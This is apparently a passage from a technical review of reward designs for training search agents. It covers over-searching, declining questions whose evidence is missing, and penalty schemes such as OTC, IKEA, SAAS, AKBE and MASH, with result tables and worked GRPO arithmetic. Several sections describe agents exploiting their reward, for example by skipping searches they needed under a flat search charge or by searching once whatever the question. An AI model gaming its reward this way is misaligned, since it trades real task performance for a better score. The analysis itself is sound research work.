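Training mainly made Qwen2.5-7B less inclined to decline questions in general, since the model had never been good at detecting missing evidence. Every model that Yang and colleagues tested declined only 5–10 percentage points more often when the evidence was gone than when it was there, so the untrained Qwen2.5-7B must have declined around 40% of the questions whose evidence was still in the corpus. Declining often was still useful, because the untrained model answered fewer than one in five questions correctly even when the evidence was there. But a reward that only brought the abstention rate back to 47% would make the model decline more often without teaching it to detect missing evidence.

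### Searching for what the agent already knows

*SAAS* trained agents with F1 as the only reward and tracked how they searched. By about step 50, almost no rollouts answered without searching. The share of searches that were redundant, meaning that the agent had already retrieved enough evidence, rose throughout training and approached 50%. The agents searched more even as the share of questions the model could answer without any search rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

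The team then tested the trained agents on seven question sets. In the table, "known questions" are those the model could answer from knowledge stored in its parameters.

| Base model | Accuracy | Searches per question | Known questions on which the agent searched | Redundant searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.5% | 2.26 | 100% | 15.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.2% | 2.94 | 100% | 15.4% |
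| Qwen3-4B | 53.6% | 2.21 | 100% | 13.3% |

The 100% figure holds for every model on all seven sets. Search-R1, which the team also tested, searched on 82.8% of known questions and made only 1.25 searches per question, so correctness-only training doesn't always lead a model to search on every known question.

Redundant searches were much rarer in these tests than late in training, so the 50% figure shouldn't be taken as typical. They were most common on questions that need only one fact. For the 7-billion-parameter agent, 30.1% of searches were redundant on the trivia set TriviaQA, compared with 3.7% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where a second or third search is often needed.

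The team also trained an agent from the same 7-billion-parameter model with a penalty for needless searches. It made 0.97 searches per question, compared with 2.94 without the penalty, and its accuracy was 48.7%, compared with 50.2%. About two extra searches per question therefore raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on average, and by around 3 to 4 points on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. Most of the searches added nothing, but together they improved accuracy slightly, so a reward that doesn't penalize searching favors an agent that makes them all.

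Results from Yang and colleagues support the view that training causes the increase in searching. On their intact multi-hop questions, using a search engine that neither model had trained with, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B made 1.22 searches per question and the exact-match agent made 2.51. Accuracy rose from 14.8% to 25.8%, so learning to search more was at least partly useful on hard questions. But nothing in the reward teaches the agent to treat easy questions differently. More searching also does not mean more checking, as Search-R1 stopped searching earlier when Yang and colleagues planted repeated false claims in the corpus.

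### What a search tool changes without further training

Merely giving a model a search tool can also make it answer questions it should decline. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple and Duke University, tested nine existing models with and without search. The models' weights were the same in both conditions, so the differences come from the tool and what it returns.

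Their test set, OverSearchQA, has 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable ones are of three kinds:

- **Answer unknown:** questions about future events or unsolved problems, such as who won the 2030 World Cup.
- **False premise:** questions that assume something untrue, such as how many eggs tigers lay.
- **Underspecified context:** questions that leave out something essential, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state.

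Xie and colleagues matched these with answerable questions of similar meaning and length, such as how many cubs a tiger gives birth to. The models could search a 2025 copy of Wikipedia up to ten times. GPT-4o-mini judged the responses and counted a request for clarification or a correction of the premise as an abstention.

| Category | Answer accuracy, without search → with search | Correct abstention, without search → with search |
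|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | 40.7% → 60.2% | 65.0% → 60.4% |
| False premise | 50.8% → 65.3% | 69.6% → 60.7% |
| Underspecified context | 73.8% → 80.6% | 27.7% → 22.0% |
| Overall | 55.5% → 68.8% | 54.7% → 47.7% |

Answer accuracy covers the answerable half of each category, and correct abstention covers the unanswerable half. Search raised answer accuracy by 13.3 percentage points and lowered correct abstention by 7.0 points. The paper gives these changes as 24.0% and 12.8%, which are relative figures.

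Even the 7.0-point average drop overstates the typical model's drop. One small model, Hermes3-3B, fell from 60.8% to 27.5% and accounts for more than half of the total. The nine models' overall scores without search also average 53.6%, not the 54.7% printed in the table. The other eight models fell from an average of 52.7% to 50.2%. Seven of them got worse and one, Kimi-K2, improved slightly, so the harm to abstention is fairly consistent, but for most models it is small compared with the gain in answer accuracy.

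Individual failures can still be striking. When asked for the latest coordinates of Atlantis, Kimi-K2 without search replied that nobody has ever confirmed a location. After one search, it presented speculation it had found as an answer, giving the coordinates of the Richat Structure, a rock formation in Mauritania, as the most promising site.

#### More searches and worse sources

Xie and colleagues also varied how many searches a model could make, raising the limit from 0 to 19 for OpenAI's o4-mini with its own search tool. Answer accuracy jumped with the first search and peaked at a limit of about seven. Correct abstention declined from 52.3% to 46.3% over the whole range. The average of the two was 57.4% with no searches, 60.85% with a limit of three and 60.05% with a limit of 19. The number of tokens used per correct response rose from 722 with no searches to 4,661 at a limit of three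 and 9,120 at 19, so raising the limit from three to 19 roughly doubled token use without improving the average.

To estimate how many searches were needless, they took questions that six models had handled correctly and made each model respond again with only its first few searches. The models had used 0.62 searches per question on average, when 0.36 would have been enough. That is about 70% more than necessary, but still far below the two or three per question that the *SAAS* team's agents made. The questions and models differ too much for a direct comparison, but the gap fits the idea that correctness-only training adds a lot of searching.

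Poor sources led to more searching. When Xie and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with a noisy collection of web pages, the cost of a correct response rose 3.6-fold, while answer accuracy fell by only 1.3 points and abstention hardly changed. Live web search gave the best answer accuracy of the four sources (72.3%) but the worst abstention (46.5%, compared with 50.2% for current Wikipedia). The web is more likely to contain the answer to an answerable question, but also something that looks like an answer to an unanswerable one.

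#### Passages that say there is no answer

Some passages state or imply that a question can't be answered, for instance by noting that historians disagree. The models correctly declined 89–99% of the time when every passage they retrieved was of this kind, but only 16–20% of the time when none was. Such passages made up only 13–22% of what the models retrieved for unanswerable questions, because people mostly write down what they know.

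This comparison doesn't prove that the passages cause the abstentions. Xie and colleagues grouped the questions by what the search engine happened to return, and the model may already recognize a question as unanswerable if its unanswerability is well documented. They tested the causal claim by adding ten artificial passages for each question that explained why the information was unavailable. Abstention rose by only 3.6 points. They suggest that the search engine ranked the new passages too low, or that ordinary passages outnumbered them.

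#### Telling the model that it may decline

Changing the prompt worked better than changing the corpus. Xie and colleagues tried three approaches on six of the models: a warning that the question might be unanswerable, the same warning with five worked examples, and a separate first step in which the model judged whether the question had an answer.

| Change | Answer accuracy | Correct abstention |
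|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 50.2% |
| Warning in the prompt | 69.9% | 60.2% |
| Warning and examples | 69.6% | 63.4% |
| Separate judgment first | 69.9% | 61.5% |
| Artificial passages in the corpus | 70.9% | 53.8% |

The warning alone raised correct abstention by ten points and lowered answer accuracy by 1.5 points. Access to search had lowered abstention by only about two points for these six models, so a short warning more than offset that drop. GPT-4o-mini also became less likely to decline a question after a run of answerable questions in the same conversation, but not after a run of unanswerable ones.

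Correctness-only training seems harder to undo in the study by Yang and colleagues, whose agents declined only 1.4–5.2% of deleted-evidence questions even though their prompts permitted abstaining. The two studies pose different problems, however. A model can often tell from the wording alone that a question about the 2030 World Cup has no answer yet, and the worked examples in Xie and colleagues' prompt are of this kind. The wording of a deleted-evidence question gives no such sign, so the agent has to conclude from its own failed searches that it should decline. Xie and colleagues did not test whether a warning helps with that.

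Their study also provides little evidence about how training affects abstention. The most relevant comparison is between two versions of Qwen3-235B, one of which has extra training in step-by-step reasoning. With search, the reasoning version correctly declined 51.2% of unanswerable questions and the ordinary version 52.5%. Without search, the figures were 53.3% and 52.8%. Developers train such models on many tasks with many rewards, so even a large gap would not have shown how a correctness-only reward affects a search agent.

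## Charging for searches

The simplest remedy for over-search is a fixed penalty for every search. Under this penalty, an ideal agent doesn't search when it can answer from memory, and stops when further searching is hopeless. A model in training makes these decisions less well because it learns by comparing its own imperfect rollouts. Researchers have therefore designed penalties that vary with the question and are smaller for necessary searches than for unnecessary ones.

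### A flat charge

Before designing their own reward, the *SAAS* team tried a fixed penalty on search calls. The agent made far fewer searches, but accuracy was lower than without the penalty, and training collapsed around step 250. The team concluded that the agent had raised its reward by avoiding searches it needed.

GRPO's arithmetic suggests how this can happen. Suppose five rollouts on a hard question all end in wrong answers, and each search costs 0.05.

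| Searches before the wrong answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1.57 |
| 1 | −0.05 | +0.59 |
| 2 | −0.10 | −0.39 |
| 2 | −0.10 | −0.39 |
| 3 | −0.15 | −1.37 |

This group contains no right answer, so it would have no effect on the model under a correctness-only reward. With the charge, it trains the model to guess without searching, on the kind of question where the model most needs to learn to search. A smaller charge would give the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. As the model searches less, more groups contain no right answer, and those groups train it to search even less. This feedback loop would be consistent with a late collapse, though the team did not test the explanation.

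If the evidence is missing, the model should learn to search less. But a group of failed rollouts looks the same whether the evidence is missing or the model hasn't yet learned to find it. Most of the later schemes avoid this problem by penalizing searches only in rollouts that end in a right answer.

### OTC: comparison with the cheapest success

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, proposed a method called OTC, for Optimal Tool Call-controlled Policy Optimization. It assumes that each question has a smallest number of searches with which a given model can answer it. Nobody knows that number in advance, so the GRPO version of OTC uses n, the fewest searches in any correct rollout on the question so far. A correct rollout with m searches then earns

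- 1, if m and n are both 0
- cos(πm/(2m + 4)), if n is 0 and m is not
- sin(πm/(m + n)), if n is above 0

The 4 in the cosine is the maximum number of searches, and a larger constant would reduce the penalty for searching. The sine expression is a simpler equivalent of the published formula. A wrong answer earns 0 regardless of the number of searches.

If the model has once answered a question correctly from memory, n = 0, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1 with no searches and cos(2π/8), or 0.71, with two. If the fewest searches it has used to answer a question correctly is two, a correct answer earns 1 with two searches and sin(4π/6), or 0.87, with four. Two extra searches therefore reduce the reward by 0.29 in the first case and 0.13 in the second.

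PPO samples one rollout per question at a time, so there is no other rollout of the same question to compare it with. The PPO version therefore applies the cosine to every question, and a right answer after two searches earns only 0.71 even when both searches were necessary.

Wang and colleagues multiply the reward for correctness by the term for searches because, when they added the two, the model earned reward by making fewer searches without answering correctly, much as in the flat-charge example.

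They compared OTC with Search-R1 on two question sets, using exact match.

| Model and training method | Natural Questions: accuracy | Searches | HotpotQA: accuracy | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 40.3% → 35.5% | 1.74 → 1.01 | 27.9% → 26.0% | 1.72 → 1.03 |
| 3B, GRPO | 40.4% → 44.4% | 1.43 → 1.01 | 31.2% → 36.5% | 1.80 → 1.39 |
| 7B, PPO | 44.9% → 44.6% | 3.28 → 1.04 | 38.0% → 38.3% | 3.74 → 1.46 |
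| 7B, GRPO | 39.9% → 44.4% | 1.70 → 0.99 | 34.1% → 36.6% | 2.11 → 1.01 |

The 7-billion-parameter PPO agent cut its searches by more than half with almost no loss of accuracy, which is the strongest result here. The gains under GRPO are harder to interpret because OTC also delayed the collapse that GRPO runs are prone to, so some of the improvement may come from steadier training. Wang and colleagues also changed the prompt to tell the model to search only when necessary, so the reward may not explain the whole drop in searches.

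An agent can lower its average number of searches without learning when to search. The 3-billion-parameter PPO agent averaged between 1.01 and 1.05 searches per question on all seven test sets, which ranged from trivia to MuSiQue's questions that take two to four steps to answer. It had apparently learned to search once, whatever the question. The 7-billion-parameter GRPO agent did adapt, averaging 0.43 searches per question on TriviaQA and 1.22 on MuSiQue.

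Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement*, found a clearer loss on hard questions when they ran OTC on Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B. On single-step questions, OTC's accuracy was less than 0.1 points below Search-R1's for both models. On multi-hop questions, accuracy fell from 45.4% with Search-R1 to 41.3% with OTC for Qwen3-4B, and from 43.2% to 40.7% for Qwen2.5-7B. This is the pattern to expect if the charge removes needed searches along with needless ones.

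*AdaTIR* (2026) also reports that OTC lowers accuracy, by 14.2% in one case, but that evidence is weaker. The task is contest mathematics with a code interpreter. The 14.2% is a relative drop that matches a fall from 23.3% to 20.0% in Wang and colleagues' own results on 30 contest problems, a difference of one problem.

### IKEA: a bonus for using memory

Huang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Internal-External Knowledge Synergistic Reasoning for Efficient Adaptive Search Agent*, trained an agent called IKEA with a bonus for right answers that use few searches. A right answer earns

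1 + 0.6 × (1 − searches/3)

which is 1.6 from memory, 1.4 after one search, 1.2 after two and 1.0 after three. A wrong answer earns 0 without a search and 0.05 after any number of searches. A rollout in the wrong format earns −1.

This strongly favors memory for an ideal agent. Suppose one search would make the answer right with probability 0.6. Searching then has an expected reward of 0.6 × 1.4 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.86, while answering from memory has an expected reward of 1.6 times the probability that memory is right. The agent should answer from memory whenever that probability is above 0.54, which is slightly below the search's 0.6.

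GRPO magnifies the 0.05 when every rollout fails, so it matters despite its small size. Huang and colleagues sampled 16 rollouts per question. If all 16 are wrong and four of them searched, those four get an advantage of +1.73 and the other twelve get −0.58. Such a group therefore trains the model to search, whereas under a flat charge it would train the model not to.

When Huang and colleagues removed the 0.05 term from the reward used to train a 3-billion-parameter model, the average number of searches fell from 1.07 to 0.89, and average accuracy fell from 48.4% to 43.2%. The 43.2% is an average of eight figures, one of which is 0.21 in a column where the others are 20.7 and 25.2. That figure was probably meant to be about 21%, which would make the average 45.8% and the loss 2.6 points instead of 5.2. Removing the bonus for few searches as well raised searches to 1.86 and left accuracy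 at 48.6%, so the complete reward saved about 0.8 searches per question while lowering accuracy by only 0.2 points.

The mix of training questions also affected searching and accuracy. Huang and colleagues first asked the model each question several times without search, and labeled the question easy if the model was right at least once and hard otherwise. They then trained on half easy and half hard questions. Training only on easy questions reduced searches to 0.49 per question and accuracy to 43.3%, while training only on hard questions raised searches to 1.44 per question.

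The best evidence that an agent learned to distinguish easy questions from hard ones comes from the 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model. On PopQA it averaged 0.56 searches per easy question and 1.09 per hard one. Over all the test sets it reached 50.1% with 0.91 searches per question, compared with 45.0% and 1.85 for Search-R1. The 3-billion-parameter version, however, averaged 1.00 searches on easy PopQA questions and 1.02 on hard ones, even though the labels came from that same model. Like the small OTC agent, it searched about once per question.

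### β-GRPO: credit only for confident searches

*Search Wisely* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) bases the reward partly on how confidently the model writes its queries, rather than on how many searches it makes. A language model assigns a probability to each token it produces. The paper's method, β-GRPO, takes the lowest probability among all the tokens in a rollout's search calls. A rollout that searches earns a reward of 1 only if its answer is right and that probability is above 0.4. A right answer without any search also earns 1, and all other rollouts earn 0.

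Wu and colleagues noticed that when a model answered the same question five times, the responses with more confident queries tended to be more accurate. The differences were modest, at most 4.1 percentage points on HotpotQA and 6.2 on Bamboogle, and some comparisons showed no difference.

The β-GRPO experiments started from a trained Search-R1 model with 3 billion parameters, because a model trained from scratch with this reward didn't learn to search effectively. Further training with β-GRPO gave an average score of 0.344 on seven question sets, compared with 0.309 for the same amount of training with ordinary GRPO. Thresholds of 0.2 and 0.6 gave average scores of 0.341 and 0.336, so the exact threshold made little difference.

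To measure over-search, Wu and colleagues asked the model to answer each of its own search queries from memory and the text so far. It could do so for 21.1% of searches after ordinary training and 19.9% after β-GRPO. They measured under-search by the error rate in steps where the model did not search, which fell further, from 42.0% to 34.7%. The method therefore seems to have reduced under-search more than over-search. Chen and colleagues found the same on Qwen3-4B, where β-GRPO cut the average number of searches on multi-hop questions only from 3.16 to 3.01 but raised accuracy by a point.

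This makes sense because the probability measures the model's confidence in its wording, which can be high for a query even when the model doesn't know the answer. In Wu and colleagues' example of a confident search, the agent copied the question into the search box almost word for word, with a confidence of 0.99. Extra searches do add tokens, and each token is another chance for the probability to fall below 0.4, but this penalizes searching only weakly and indirectly.

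### SAAS: rollouts with and without search

The *SAAS* method tests directly whether the model needs to search. For each training question, the model produces eight rollouts, four with search and four without. Their results determine the charge:

- If at least two of the four rollouts without search are right, memory is sufficient. A rollout with N searches pays αN, where α is 0.05.
- If none of those four is right but at least one rollout with search is, the question needs searching. Let N_min be the smallest number of searches in a right rollout. Only searches beyond N_min cost 0.05 each.
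- Otherwise the evidence is inconclusive, and searches are free.

The basic reward is F1, and the charge applies only when F1 is 1. Because the model generates new rollouts throughout training, a question can move from the second group to the first as the model learns its answer.

GRPO amplifies the 0.05 penalty on questions the agent has mastered. Suppose memory is sufficient and the four rollouts with search available are all right, after 0, 1, 1 and 2 searches. Their advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so training strongly favors answering without searching. On a question that needs searching, suppose two rollouts are wrong, one is right after two searches and one is right after four. The rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 0.90, and the advantages are −1.00, −1.00, +1.10 and +0.89. Training still strongly reinforces the four-search rollout, because being right affects the reward much more than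 the two surplus searches do.

The curriculum adds further protection by training the model in two stages. The first stage rewards F1 alone, with no charge for searches. The second adds the charge once the model's score on validation questions stops improving. In the 3-billion-parameter run, the average number of searches then dropped from about 2.0 to below 1.0, while F1 dipped slightly and recovered.

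The team compared the result with GRPO training on F1 alone.

| Base model | Accuracy | Searches per question | Known questions on which the agent searched | Redundant searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.5% → 45.8% | 2.26 → 1.13 | 100% → 60.6% | 15.6% → 10.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.2% → 48.7% | 2.94 → 0.97 | 100% → 45.9% | 15.4% → 6.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.6% → 52.8% | 2.21 → 1.25 | 100% → 47.5% | 13.3% → 6.1% |

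The agents made 43–67% fewer searches and lost 0.7 to 1.5 points of accuracy. The loss appears with all three models, so it is probably real, although the paper describes accuracy as preserved. Per 100 questions, the 7-billion-parameter model made 197 fewer searches and gave 1.5 fewer right answers, so the reduction is worthwhile if a right answer is worth less than about 130 searches.

The agents still searched on roughly half of the questions they could answer from memory, so they had learned only part of the distinction built into the reward.

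Delaying the charge mattered more than any other part of the design the team tested. When the charge applied from the start, the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 45.8% to 40.9%, although it made only slightly fewer searches (0.95 instead of 1.13). When the team classified the questions only once, using the untrained model, accuracy was 42.8%. *Act Wisely* (Yan, 2026) describes a similar order of learning for an agent that works with images, which first learns to solve tasks and then to rely less on tools.

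Combining F1 with a search charge on perfect answers only can make a worse answer score higher. If memory is sufficient, a perfect answer after five searches earns 0.75, while an imperfect answer with an F1 of 0.8 is not charged and earns 0.8.

### AKBE: leaving the reward alone

Chen and colleagues argue against including the number of searches in the reward. They say that if fewer searches bring more reward, the model can increase its reward by searching less everywhere, even when it needs to search. Their method, AKBE, also compares rollouts with and without search, but uses the comparison to choose examples for the model to imitate. The reward stays at 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a badly formatted response.

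| Right with search? | Right without search? | Example to imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The right rollout with the fewest searches |
| Yes | Yes | A right rollout without search |
| No | Yes | A right rollout without search |
| No | No | None |

At each step, the model trains on its ordinary GRPO rollouts and, with a small weight, on imitating the chosen examples. The third row covers questions where searching misled the model.

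On Qwen3-4B, AKBE raised average accuracy over seven question sets by 1.85 points and cut searches by 18%. Each training step was also 15% faster, because rollouts without search are quick and those with search became shorter. On multi-hop questions, AKBE outperformed the alternatives that Chen and colleagues tested.

| Method, Qwen3-4B, multi-hop questions | Accuracy | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
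| Search-R1 | 45.4% | 3.16 |
| OTC | 41.3% | 2.06 |
| β-GRPO | 46.4% | 3.01 |
| AKBE | 46.8% | 2.60 |
| AKBE with examples from a finished model | 45.8% | 2.45 |

These results support the criticism of OTC, but they don't settle whether charging for searches is a mistake. The comparison leaves out SAAS, whose charge depends on whether the question needs a search. AKBE also removes far fewer searches than SAAS or OTC, and the first searches removed are presumably the least useful. When Chen and colleagues pushed AKBE to remove more, it lost accuracy too. Accuracy fell sharply when the weight on imitation went above 0.2, and it dropped to 43.6%, with 2.15 searches, without the examples from the first row.

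AKBE's test for what the model knows is also lenient, since one right answer among eight rollouts without search is enough. If the model answers a question correctly from memory 20% of the time, at least one of eight attempts succeeds with probability 0.83. The model is then trained to answer from memory, even if searching would make it right far more often. SAAS requires two right answers in four attempts, which would happen with probability 0.18 on the same question. AKBE's low imitation weight, 0.05 in the best setting, probably limits the damage, since the ordinary reward still favors searching on such a question.

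### Paying for more searching

Some researchers worry instead that agents stop searching too soon, and Yang and colleagues provide good evidence that they do. When they added eight copies of a false claim to the corpus, Search-R1 searched 1.91 times per question instead of 2.49, because it stopped at the first passage that stated an answer. Agents switched to the false answer on 70–85% of the questions they had previously answered correctly if they hadn't retrieved the real evidence, and on 25–34% if they had. Another search could have been very valuable to these agents.

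*SIGHT* (2026) adds 0.1 to the reward if the agent searched and its answer overlaps at all with the reference. It also gives partial credit of 0.2 when the evidence the agent extracted contains the right answer, even if the final answer is wrong. An agent that already knows the answer gets 1.1 with a search and 1.0 without one, so the 0.1 bonus directly rewards needless searching. The 0.2 credit is better targeted because the agent has to find something useful to get it.

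*ReZero* (2025), by Dao and Le, rewards the agent for trying again after a failed search. *Pangu DeepDiver* (2025) gives extra reward for successful searches on questions that the model fails without searching. This condition resembles the SAAS test for questions that need a search, but DeepDiver adds a bonus where SAAS waives the charge. Rewarding retries is useful when the first query was poor, but it also encourages the agent to keep searching when the corpus lacks the evidence.

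### What happens when the search fails

The next table shows the rewards for a question whose evidence is missing from the corpus, assuming that guesses are completely wrong and the output has the right format.

| Scheme | Wrong answer, no search | Wrong answer after three searches | "I don't know" after three searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat charge of 0.05 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| OTC, β-GRPO, SAAS, AKBE, SIGHT | 0 | 0 | 0 |
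| IKEA | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| EchoSpec | −0.1 | −0.1, plus a possible bonus | 1, plus a possible bonus |

When rollouts fail on a question both with and without search, only the flat charge gives the agent a reason to stop searching early, and only EchoSpec gives it a reason to decline. SAAS does not charge for searches on such a question, both because no rollout is fully correct and because no rollout shows that the question needs a search. The agent can therefore use all five of its permitted searches and then guess without penalty. AKBE also gives the agent no example to imitate on these questions.

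Penalizing searches only in successful rollouts prevents collapse, where the model learns to avoid difficult searches, but it also leaves every failed search unpenalized. This problem doesn't show up in training for OTC, IKEA, β-GRPO and SAAS. They all train on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, where every training question has a reference answer, so declining never earns a reward.

### Combining all three prices

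EchoSpec is the closest of these schemes to an objective that prices errors, abstentions and searches together. Yang and colleagues train on different versions of the corpus, including one with the evidence deleted. Declining earns 1 if the evidence is gone and 0 if it is there, and a wrong answer costs 0.1 in either case. The search term is a bonus for what the agent finds, proportional to

(1 if it retrieved the passage with the answer) + 0.5 × (share of the linking articles it retrieved)

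The linking articles are the ones that lead from the question to that passage. When the corpus contained eight copies of a false claim, the full method, which also includes a warm start, nearly quadrupled the share of rollouts that reached the real evidence, to 26–27%.

This term has the opposite sign from a search penalty. When the passage is missing, the agent can still earn the bonus for linking articles, and it is not penalized for using all four of its searches before declining. The warm start also encourages this, because its examples of declining all contain at least three searches. EchoSpec therefore teaches the agent to search thoroughly before declining, which suits a user who cares more about reliability than about limiting searches.

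Two other works from 2026 combine some of these penalties. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), which trains models to use tools, penalizes tool calls that exceed the number in a reference solution by more than some margin. On examples that call for no tool, the model receives a reward of 1 if it makes no call and 0 otherwise. This teaches it to recognize such examples at the start, but an agent that searched once and then declined would receive 0.

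*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) is a theoretical study of an agent that can search for missing information or ask a human. Once the agent has asked and is waiting, another search is worthwhile if

q × (answer fee + expected cost of waiting) > cost of the search

where q is the probability that the search succeeds. Each failure lowers q, so the agent stops after a certain number of failures, as the ideal agent did on question B. Asking takes the place of declining, and a small fee for asking can change the order of actions: the agent asks immediately and searches while it waits.

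Simply adding a flat penalty per search to the wrong-answer penalty would bring back the danger of collapse. Suppose the wrong-answer penalty is λ = 1, the penalty per search is c = 0.05, and five rollouts on a hard but answerable question all fail. One declines at once, one declines after two searches, and three guess wrongly after 0, 1 and 3 searches. Their rewards are 0, −0.10, −1.00, −1.05 and −1.15, so declining without a search gets the largest advantage, +1.32.

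Deleted-evidence questions offer a possible way around this, because the designer knows that searching can't help on them. Suppose 30% of training questions have their evidence deleted, and each search carries a penalty of 0.1 on those questions and none on the rest. The agent can't tell which kind of question it has, so the expected penalty for a search is 0.1 times the probability that the evidence is gone. With the numbers from question B, the expected penalty is 0.030 for the first search, then 0.052, 0.073 and 0.087 as searches fail. The value of the next search falls from 0.336 to 0.232, 0.130 and then 0.062. The fourth search is worth less than its expected penalty, so an ideal agent would stop after three failures, as it did under a flat penalty of 0.1.

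Such a charge would not penalize searches on answerable questions while the model is still learning to search for their answers. It would not discourage needless searches on questions whose answers the model already knows, which would still require a charge like the one in SAAS. It would also work only for questions whose evidence the designer can find and remove.

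## Treating a search request as an admission of not knowing

A search penalty can also produce abstentions. If an agent has learned to search only when its memory isn't good enough, a search request suggests that it doesn't know the answer. A program with no search engine can then treat the request as "I don't know".

Gul, Cardie and Goyal (2025), in *Pay-Per-Search Models Are Abstention Models*, built a training method on this idea at Cornell University. They call it MASH, for Modeling Abstention via Selective Help-seeking, and presented it as *MASH* at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. The reward has no term for abstention:

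reward = correctness × search penalty

Correctness here means exact match, and the search penalty is a multiplier between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the model makes more searches in a rollout. After training, the same model can run with a search engine as an ordinary search agent, or without one, in which case the program stops it as soon as it requests a search and counts the request as an abstention. In Gul and colleagues' illustration, the model names the first US president from memory but requests a search when asked who played Benjamin Pierce in the television series *M\*A\*S\*H*.

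### When the best policy answers from memory

Gul and colleagues prove that the best policy under this reward answers from memory exactly when its accuracy without searching exceeds the best expected reward it could get by searching. (In a tie, both choices are equally good.) On any question, a policy's expected reward is the average of what it earns with no searches, one search, two searches and so on, weighted by how often it makes each number of searches. A weighted average can't exceed its largest component, so the best policy always uses the number of searches with the highest expected reward. A right answer without a search earns 1, so the expected reward for answering from memory equals the accuracy. The proof assumes that training can't teach the model all the missing facts.

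When only one search is allowed, this is Ding and colleagues' retrieval rule. If a search multiplies the reward by 0.5 and leads to a right answer with probability 0.6, its expected reward is 0.30, so the agent should answer from memory when it is more than 30% likely to be right.

The rule gives an odd result on one of the three invented questions from the earlier derivation. The figures below for one search assume that the agent guesses from memory if the search finds nothing, since a wrong answer carries no penalty under MASH.

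| Question | Right from memory | Right after one search | Reward for searching | Best choice under MASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.49 | Answer |
| B | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.25 | Search |
| C | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.07 | Answer |

An agent requests a search when searching looks more promising than answering from memory, which is not quite the same as not knowing the answer. If the search engine were removed, the agent would correctly abstain on B. On C it would answer, although it is wrong nine times out of ten, because the corpus probably lacks the evidence and searching is even less likely to succeed than guessing.

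### Three search penalties

Gul and colleagues tried three versions of the penalty. Each compares m, the number of searches in a rollout, with n, the fewest searches in any correct rollout in the same GRPO group of 16.

- **Exponential decay** multiplies the reward by λ^(m−n). Here λ is a discount, not the wrong-answer penalty. It was 0.5 for Natural Questions and 0.8 for the two multi-hop sets, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA.
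- **OTC** is Wang and colleagues' formula, with a maximum of five searches.
- **OTC-Strict** gives 0 to any rollout that searched if another rollout was right without searching. Otherwise it is the same as OTC.

The table gives the reward for a right answer.

| Penalty | One search, none needed | Two searches, none needed | Two searches, one needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTC | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
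| Exponential decay, λ = 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Exponential decay, λ = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| OTC-Strict | 0 | 0 | 0.87 |

The proof assumes a fixed penalty, but these penalties depend on what the other rollouts do. Under OTC-Strict, a rollout that searched once keeps its reward only if every rollout that answered from memory was wrong. Suppose again that a search leads to a right answer with probability 0.6. If two other rollouts in the group answer from memory, memory becomes the better choice once it is right about 30% of the time. If eight do, that threshold falls to about 16%. The threshold therefore shifts during training as the model answers from memory more or less often.

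If every rollout searches once, n is 1 and the multiplier is 1 under all three penalties, even on a question the model could answer from memory. The penalty applies only when some rollout happens to answer correctly from memory. A model that always searches can therefore keep doing so without losing reward.

### The warm start

To avoid this trap, Gul and colleagues fine-tune the model on examples with varied numbers of searches before reinforcement learning begins. They take 1,000 questions from each training set and randomly assign each question a target of zero, one or two searches. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, writes five rollouts per question with exactly that many searches. The program keeps a correct rollout if there is one, and otherwise keeps the rollout with the shortest answer. About 35% of the resulting examples end in a wrong answer, which is unsurprising because the targets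 are set without regard to how many searches each question needs.

The wrong answers do little harm, because the examples are meant to teach variety and the search format. After the warm start, roughly a third of the rollouts on any question use no search, a third use one and a third use two. When the model knows the answer, rollouts without a search get the highest reward and GRPO reinforces them, but when it doesn't, only rollouts with a search get any reward. Both comparisons require rollouts in the same group to use different numbers of searches.

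The random counts also keep the examples from reflecting what the larger model knows. If the 32-billion-parameter model had searched only when it needed to, the small model would have learned to search for what the larger model didn't know, rather than what it didn't know itself. Measurements before and after reinforcement learning confirm that the small model learns from the reward to distinguish questions it can answer from those it can't. On Natural Questions, the warm-started model requested a search on 66% of the questions that the base model never got right, and on 65% of those it always got right. After training with OTC-Strict, the figures were 85% and 19%.

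Without the warm start, the harsher penalties often led the model to stop searching. OTC-Strict ended with no searches on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, and exponential decay did the same on 2WikiMultiHopQA. These runs were about as accurate as a model trained without a search engine. But the warm start wasn't always necessary. On Natural Questions, OTC-Strict without it reached a reasonable balance of 52.4% accuracy with 0.49 searches per question.

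### Results with a search engine

The main experiments used the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, trained separately for each question set. A language model judged the test answers, so the accuracies are higher than exact-match scoring would give.

| Method | Natural Questions: accuracy | Searches | HotpotQA: accuracy | Searches | 2WikiMultiHopQA: accuracy | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
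| Trained without search | 26.0% | 0 | 26.5% | 0 | 9.2% | 0 |
| Search-R1 | 57.3% | 1.00 | 56.3% | 3.00 | 45.4% | 3.00 |
| OTC, no warm start | 58.9% | 1.00 | 44.8% | 0.81 | 39.6% | 1.57 |
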